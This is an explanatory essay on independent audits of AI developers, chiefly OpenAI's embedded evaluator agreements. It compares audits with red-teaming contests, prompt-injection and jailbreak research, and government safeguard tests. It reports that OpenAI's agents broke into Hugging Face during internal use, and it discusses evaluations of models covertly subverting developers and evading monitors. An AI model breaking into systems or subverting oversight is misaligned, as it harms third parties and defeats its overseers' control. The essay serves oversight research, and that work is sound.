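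Outsiders got some of that access in the summer, when two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The shortage of time limited the investigation as seriously as any restriction on what the investigators could open.

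From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

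OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. There is a good case for keeping the details private, since a full account of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them. Hiding the existence of a redaction is harder to justify. A note that OpenAI had removed a passage would give readers reason to be more cautious without revealing what the passage contained. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

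### The promises of September

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The phrase is vague, because a junior engineer and the head of a safety team may have very different access to secrets.

Six days later, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter were much more specific. They asked for access equivalent to that of senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties. This was one of five minimum conditions:

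- **Independence.** The developer must not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator must have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer, and its payment must not depend on what it finds.
- **Several viewpoints.** The developer should embed more than one organisation, cover a range of risks, and let the evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
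- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should follow a process with a time limit, and only for a short list of reasons, such as security and privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
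- **Access.** Besides the same systems and data as senior staff, evaluators should have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees.

OpenAI soon published its own expectations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named four areas of work and seven principles, one of which was time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers, but much less sense for a finding about a decision, such as a manager overriding a warning, where there is nothing to patch. The principle is compatible with the Forum's conditions as long as the delay has a firm end date and doesn't let the company block publication.

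The evaluators also explained what access they needed. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In October, METR proposed that outsiders who study unreleased models should ideally have access similar to an employee's to code and infrastructure, including training code.

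Anthropic and OpenAI chose different kinds of partners. Anthropic made its agreement with Accenture, while OpenAI turned to four organisations that specialise in AI.

### OpenAI's agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge made in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He still welcomed the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), because the partners were credible and nobody had forced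 OpenAI to go this far.

Apollo agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessment covers four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records from its monitoring systems. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

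METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It can sample checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from that run. OpenAI selected this material, but METR sets its own priorities within these limits and can choose its questions fairly freely. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

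Transluce, by contrast, will check whether OpenAI's own tests are good at detecting deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff whom OpenAI has approved will work on site for six weeks from early December. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents, which contain OpenAI's arguments that a system is safe enough. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

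According to the announcement, Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. The note on independence in METR's Sol evaluation covers confidentiality and approval but not payment.

Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to specialist help than to an audit that outsiders can rely on.

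| Review | What the evaluators could see | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Top internal models with raw reasoning; information on internal use and monitoring | Any company could leave silently | Companies controlled their non-public facts but not the public report |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | Remote access to models | OpenAI had to approve the text |
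| Hugging Face inquiry | A large volume of material on the incident | Six days on site, over three visits | Investigators published their findings in August |
| METR and Redwood pilot | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | One researcher each, with an escort and OpenAI's devices | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo, from November | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact; special rule for staff interviews |
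| METR, from November | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce, from December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI approves the evaluators and any extra access | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can redact; no results on internal-only models |
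| Goodfire, from November | Internal workings of models during training | OpenAI promises "deep access" without defining it | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

### What "employee-like" meant in practice

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show an evaluator what worried the staff before anyone wrote a formal document.

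OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo's evaluators may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who is not on the list approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee therefore can't properly raise a private concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. This makes interviews less useful for hearing doubts that nobody wrote down, which is one of the main reasons to interview staff.

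Apollo also can't publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an approved engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo has to find independent evidence, perhaps in the logs, or get OpenAI to confirm the statement in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or have heard only a rumour. But when Apollo lacks access to the relevant records, OpenAI in effect decides whether the public hears the claim.

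OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Security is also an argument for limiting access. CNA cites Reuters reporting that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and a company's internal messages would contain a lot of it.

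These are reasons to delay employee-like access, but they don't show that OpenAI has given it. Transluce, which had no obvious motive to play down its own agreement, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It also says both sides intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. This supports OpenAI's description of the pilot as a first phase, although the two sides have not finalised the details.

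### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Meinke as writing that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". In a memo, Nightingale's researchers had also called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

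Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

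The two accounts are partly compatible. Everything on Chen's list could relate to a single stage of one model's training, since the largest run he refers to is a reinforcement learning run. That material would be valuable for assessing Apollo's first claim, about whether training encouraged subversion. It would be of very little use for assessing the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because this depends on what the models did after training. OpenAI had said from the start that the assessment would have two stages, and its list of materials applied only to the first. So the disagreement may be about whether access will expand beyond its current level.

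Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and Infobae reports that OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Apollo's final report has no announced date. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the limits of its work, and the dispute shows why openness about access is valuable. By contrast, under the terms of the METR and Redwood pilot, readers might never have learned that OpenAI had redacted something.

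### The dismissed employees

Three OpenAI employees who had worked on safety lost their jobs before the November announcement. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact at OpenAI for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not there to do one specific job. In his view, Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

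OpenAI says the programme's November agreements are a beginning and that it intends to expand them. The NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's site includes no reason from the company for the dismissals, and their timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI fired the three for supporting outside evaluators. Korbak may also have a grievance against his former employer, but the published terms support his claim that the assessors lack employee-level access. The follow-up work in 2027 will be a better test of his claim that OpenAI wants to abandon the promise.

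The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Outside evaluators rely on employees to explain the systems and point out where to look. When an employee who did this loses his job, his colleagues may become more guarded, even if he was dismissed for another reason. The Forum's condition on retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who help them.

### How the engagements measure up to the Forum's conditions

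None of OpenAI's November agreements has so far met the Forum's condition on access. Transluce says so directly, Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims and models, and METR's first assessment covers one training run. The METR and Redwood pilot probably came closest in technical depth because its two researchers could examine internal code, but they worked under escort for three weeks and did not have the freedom of senior employees.

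Transluce is the most independent of these evaluators. It takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, subject to restrictions on what it can include. METR's Frontier Risk Report was also fairly independent because no company had the right to approve the text, although METR's account of protecting its relationships shows that formal control doesn't remove every pressure. The Sol evaluation failed the independence condition because OpenAI's lawyers had to approve it. Accenture also appears to fail it at Anthropic. NPR found that Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other significant commercial business. OpenAI doesn't own Goodfire, which reportedly turned down an acquisition worth more than $5 billion, but Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers.

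OpenAI partly meets the condition of having several viewpoints, because it has brought in four organisations with different methods. But all four focus on how models behave and whether safeguards catch them, and the Forum wanted evaluators across a range of priority risks. A biology specialist, for instance, would add expertise that none of the four was brought in to provide.

Even a single engagement can be open in some ways and closed in others. METR was very open about the weaknesses of its Frontier Risk Report, but the silent exit could have hidden a company's participation. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take complaints there directly, which is close to what the Forum asked for. Yet it can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public may learn least about these models, which outsiders have had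 the least chance to test. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", a much broader category than the Forum's list allows. Apollo's terms protect it against redactions made only to hide bad news, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

Protection from retaliation is the least developed of the five. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its announcement mentions no safeguard against a lawsuit. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, but that still depends on OpenAI's agreement, so it will write its first report while the terms of the second are still undecided.

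## How does an audit compare with outside red-teaming?

An outside red team looks for failures. An auditor may run some of the same tests, such as trying to get chemical-weapon instructions out of a chatbot, but uses them to judge how far the developer's claim holds, and so has to weigh all the relevant evidence, including the tests the system passed. A red team also often needs only an ordinary account, whereas OpenAI's embedded evaluators couldn't start until the company had agreed to their terms.

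| | Audit | Outside red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To judge how far a claim or standard holds | To find a way to make the system fail |
| Access | A contract may open unreleased models, records and staff | Usually the public product, or a copy set up for a contest |
| Choice of target | The claim, which the auditor and developer agree on | Whatever looks weakest, or whatever earns a prize |
| Reward | A fee or grant that shouldn't depend on the result | Often money or reputation for each success |
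| Output | A conclusion with its scope and level of confidence | Working examples of failure |
| Meaning of a clean result | The claim survived these checks, under stated assumptions | This team found nothing in the time it had |

A sceptic can check a successful attack by repeating it, but nobody can infer from it how often the system fails in ordinary use or whether the company took reasonable care. Red teams cannot test some claims at all. If a developer claims that its safety committee reviewed every release, prompting the chatbot cannot confirm or refute this.

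Auditors and red teams also tend to be paid differently. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says the payment never depends on their results. Contest organisers pay for successful attacks, so contestants have a strong reason to keep searching but little reason to record how well a system resisted attack.

OpenAI treats red-teaming as separate from outside assessment. It uses red teams to stress-test particular safeguards and to collect material for new evaluations. Some of its outside assessments involve no attacks. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It changed the fine-tuning process in response, and published its reasons for rejecting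 some of their other recommendations.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 requests drawn at random from a product's normal traffic and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and lower when *p* is higher, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests with no failures.

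If the product handles ten million requests a day, a limit of 0.1% is consistent with up to 10,000 dangerous answers daily. The real number could also be zero, and the auditor can't tell from these results. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of user requests.

Even the figure of 10,000 depends on the auditor recognising every dangerous answer. If the grading catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 20,000. The figure also holds only if the developer leaves the product unchanged after the test and the model doesn't behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

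This calculation describes the average request, so it is little help in estimating the risk from someone who searches for an input that fails. Suppose one request in 100 million gets past the safeguards. The auditor's 3,000 tests would have about a 0.003% chance of including such a request, and ordinary users would together send one roughly every ten days. But an attacker who finds the right wording can send it repeatedly, perhaps succeeding almost every time, and post it online for others.

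An attacker doesn't need a reliable method. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer's best defence may then be to notice the failed attempts and close the account before one succeeds.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a standard collection of known attacks, but real attackers have no reason to stick to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

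Two of the defences rely on how the developer presents instructions and outside material to the model. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who between them found a successful attack in every scenario, including those where the ready-made attacks had all failed.

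Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, while a commercial product may combine several. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Real products may therefore be harder to attack than these results suggest. Still, an auditor who reads that a filter stopped 99% of attacks should ask who tried to beat that filter, and with what resources.

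### What public contests have found

A public contest can bring in far more attackers than an evaluator could employ. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran one in which participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several developers sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

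The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. The organisers also rewarded speed and first successes, and some people probably took part for the reputation, so this isn't the true price of an attack. But a developer can evidently buy a very large search for less than a typical audit costs.

Contestants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they addressed the agent directly and in 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Everyone in the contest was trying to cause a failure, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The rates also depend on the contest's schedule. OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated the success rate against it.

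The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

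A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan counted 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes helped the company analyse the data (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the share of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and that the more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An auditor could therefore use attacks on one company's model to choose tests for another's.

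If the attempts had been spread evenly across the models, each would have faced about 21,000. If a model had survived them all, that would have been better evidence that it could resist skilled attackers than surviving 21,000 random questions. But nobody could have used the rule of three to turn that result into a failure rate, because the rule assumes that tests are random, and contestants choose their own.

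### How long an attack takes

If skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, an auditor can learn more from how long they take than from whether they succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. For the second system, an expert spent more than seven hours developing a new attack, about 40 times as much effort.

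UK AISI still found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The fortyfold difference also comes from only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An audit that reported only the biological result would make the model look much better protected than it was.

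These times can also go out of date quickly. UK AISI has since announced an automated attack on the best-defended systems, so a future attacker may not need hours of expert work. But a jailbreak doesn't prove that the attacker could do harm, because the model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

### The joint tests with OpenAI

In 2025, British and American government testers combined inside knowledge with deliberate attacks in voluntary work with OpenAI. The American team, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and used it to learn how the system was built. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that when the team attacked the product after release, it found two security flaws, which it first thought nobody could exploit because of the product's other protections.

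CAISI then got past those protections about half the time by combining the software flaws with an attack on the AI agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A reviewer who had checked the software and the model separately might have missed the danger, because it came from using the two weaknesses together.

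UK AISI's work lasted longer and covered the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some protections, internal policy guidance, and the raw reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off automatic account bans for the testers. UK AISI attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

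UK AISI's testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining its filters. UK AISI confirmed that it had benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

The access made the search more efficient but less realistic. An ordinary criminal can't read the monitor's reasoning and would probably lose their account after enough suspicious requests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

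This is close to an audit conclusion, because it covers how well the safeguards hold and against whom. But the public learned the details mainly from the company under review. NIST (2025), the American agency that houses CAISI, referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts for the improvements. An independent report could have described the remaining faults as well as those the company had fixed.

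### What outsiders miss

Most outside red teams don't get this kind of help, so they mainly test products that are already public. The 2025 contest did include several unreleased models, but only because developers had made them available. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may also have research models, special versions for individual customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outside red teams can't attack these systems if they don't know about them.

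Outside red-teamers cannot watch how a company uses its own models, as in the internal test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor with access to logs and staff would have had a better chance of noticing the danger, but only if the audit covered that test.

An outside red team also learns little from the public product about how well the company protects its weights and research. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. A red team can test this protection only with the company's permission, since breaking into its network uninvited would normally be a crime.

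Auditors also miss things. A small team with three weeks can't match the variety of ideas that 2,000 contestants bring, and it may spend most of its time on the systems that are easiest to examine. Outsiders who use a product for unusual purposes, or in less common languages, may find failures that neither the developer nor the auditor thought to test for.

### Reporting a flaw

An outsider who finds a serious failure has to decide whom to tell. At a 2024 workshop described on Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compared AI research with penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems. Penetration testers have rules about whom to notify and when, but Carlini said AI researchers had no such routine. For example, if a flaw affects every business that builds on a model, it isn't clear whether the researcher should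 tell only the developer or those businesses as well.

Another speaker at the workshop proposed a system of "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would be based on the one for software and include a process for deciding disputed cases. Disputes are likely because a developer may regard a biased or harmful answer as acceptable behaviour rather than a defect. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that companies differ significantly in whether they acknowledge flaws specific to AI.

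Some developers offer bounties, payments for reporting a flaw privately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI said such programmes could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Bounties give a skilled person who finds a jailbreak a better option than selling it or posting it online, and they encourage people to keep looking for flaws after a model's release.

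However, the companies control the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept grading under criteria they can't see (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). They also need the company's express consent to disclose anything outside the programme.

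Keeping a dangerous attack secret makes sense while it still works. But if the secrecy continues after the fix, outsiders can't tell whether a programme has published little because the safeguards are strong or because many reports were withheld. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, Gleave describes uneven treatment. The companies listen, but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

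### Safe harbours and the risk of misuse

Researchers without an agreement run a legal risk even when they intend to help. Many terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a company can close a researcher's account or sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* summarises a study of seven leading AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal behind that study, the speaker adds that researchers may avoid certain projects because they hope to work at these companies.

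A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules for good-faith research. Researchers who test ordinary software already have some protection of this kind. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main American computer-crime law. But this policy restrains only prosecutors, so a company can still close a researcher's account or sue.

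It is also unclear whether protections written for security research cover other tests of AI. Looking for a way to steal data is plainly security research, but checking whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not be. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs, according to Freedom to Tinker.

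In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. It could save researchers from interpreting a different set of rules for each product. But adoption is voluntary, so a developer that fears embarrassment can decline. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in companies inviting more outside testing.

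The main objection to safe harbours is that they could shelter misuse. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and the company might hesitate to close the account. UK AISI found that OpenAI's ability to ban attackers helped make a universal jailbreak hard to develop, and such hesitation would weaken that safeguard. A blanket exemption for anyone who claims good intentions would therefore be a mistake.

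A narrower exemption would be easier to defend. Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on whether the researcher or auditor follows established best practice, and to avoid a gap in liability. The rules could require researchers to register beforehand, report dangerous findings promptly and keep harmful instructions private. Researchers who broke the rules would lose their protection. A safe harbour also need not include access to a model without filters, so someone posing as a researcher might not gain any new ability.

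Registration brings back part of the original problem if the developer decides who qualifies, because the developer could favour friendly researchers or reject those most likely to embarrass it. An outside body could approve applicants instead, but it would need money and the expertise to recognise a dangerous project. For most tests, such as those for bias or privacy leaks, the risk of misuse is low enough that a company could offer protection without requiring prior approval.

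### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader of an audit still needs to know how confident to be in its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The access levels described earlier, AL1 to AL3, cover only what a reviewer can see. An AAL also reflects how long the audit lasts, how much of the company it covers, and what the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL grades the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

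| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions; limited documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, decision records, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
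| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | No attacker has a method of evasion unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

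At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but can't detect a secret model or a deliberate lie. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which includes repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model under review is the one customers use. This is enough to catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but a company that hides things well could still deceive the auditor.

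AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for cases where the company might cheat. An AAL-3 auditor would account for the company's computing power to find secret training runs. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable enough for an arms-control treaty, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. It would require secure hardware and record-keeping that don't yet work at this scale. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 currently infeasible. The dates they give for reaching both levels assume that major investment begins soon, and they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

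AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI resembles an AAL-2 audit in length, and it includes access to some training data and interviews with staff. But it covers only a few agreed claims about subversion, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo interviews. An AAL-2 audit would cover the company's practices more broadly, including how it decides whether to release a model.

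Red-teaming is part of the auditor's work in this scheme. An AAL-1 audit includes limited red-teaming, and an AAL-2 audit includes much more extensive and targeted testing. At AAL-4, red-teamers would also try to defeat the monitoring system, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for revealing hidden computing power or theft. Higher levels therefore require evidence from people who tried to disprove the company's claims, as well as better access to its records.

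Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, which might include the same model, filter settings and tool connections. If one of these changes, the auditor should withdraw the conclusion until someone has checked the new version. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but the product could go through several versions before a one-year certificate expired.

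Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic, in-depth reviews of a company's governance and safety culture, which change more slowly than other parts of the company, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. They suggest automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. At AAL-3, the auditor's own systems would detect a significant change, and the certification would then lapse automatically.

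## Can a neutral reviewer protect the public without an adversary's search?

A neutral reviewer gains nothing from clearing or condemning a model, so readers can trust its conclusion more. But the reviewer also has little reason to spend another week looking for faults. An adversary, such as a rival company or a criminal who wants to get past the safeguards, has a strong reason to keep searching because they benefit from finding faults.

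Courts have long dealt with the same problem. In the adversarial procedure, common in English-speaking countries, each side gathers the evidence that helps it, and a judge or jury decides between them. In the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge helps gather the evidence. An AI audit is closer to the inquisitorial procedure because one reviewer examines both the strengths and weaknesses of a developer's claim. Economists have studied when a decision-maker needs opposing sides to search for evidence and when a single investigator is enough.

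### When the developer's own evidence is enough

Suppose a regulator knows that a developer has tested how well its model resists misuse, but not whether the result was good, middling or poor. The developer can keep the result secret but can't falsify it. A developer with a good result will publish it. The regulator then knows that any silent developer has a middling or poor result, so a developer with a middling result will publish too, to avoid being taken for one with a poor result. Only developers with poor results stay silent, so the regulator can infer their results without an adversary's search.

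*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this reasoning holds. The decision-maker has to understand what the interested party wants, know which facts it could have disclosed, and draw the right conclusion from its silence. A less sophisticated or less informed decision-maker may need competing parties, though competition alone isn't generally enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to reveal what the other would like to hide. In some settings, the decision-maker needs both competing parties and considerable scepticism.

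The public rarely meets these conditions when it reads a developer's safety claims. Readers can't be suspicious about a missing test result if they don't know the test took place. A reviewer with a full list of the developer's internal tests is in a better position, even without seeing every result.

People are also too trusting when they do know that something is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5 to reveal truthfully or withhold. A second player, the guesser, then guessed the number. Senders earned more for high guesses, and guessers for accurate ones. In theory, senders should reveal everything above 1. They nearly always revealed the highest numbers but withheld some of the middle ones, and they earned more by doing so because guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when a number was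 withheld.

The guessers improved when they learned the true number after every round, but much more slowly when the feedback was less direct. Readers of a system card seldom get such feedback, so they have little opportunity to learn how much to worry about what the card leaves out.

A developer can also mislead by publishing selectively. It could run 20 tests and publish only the best three, all of them accurate. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the effects of this kind of selection from those of concealment. Senders chose which pieces of verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, and the results matched the main qualitative predictions of the theory. A reviewer who only checks whether published results are true won't catch this selection, so the reviewer also has to ask how the developer chose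 which results to publish.

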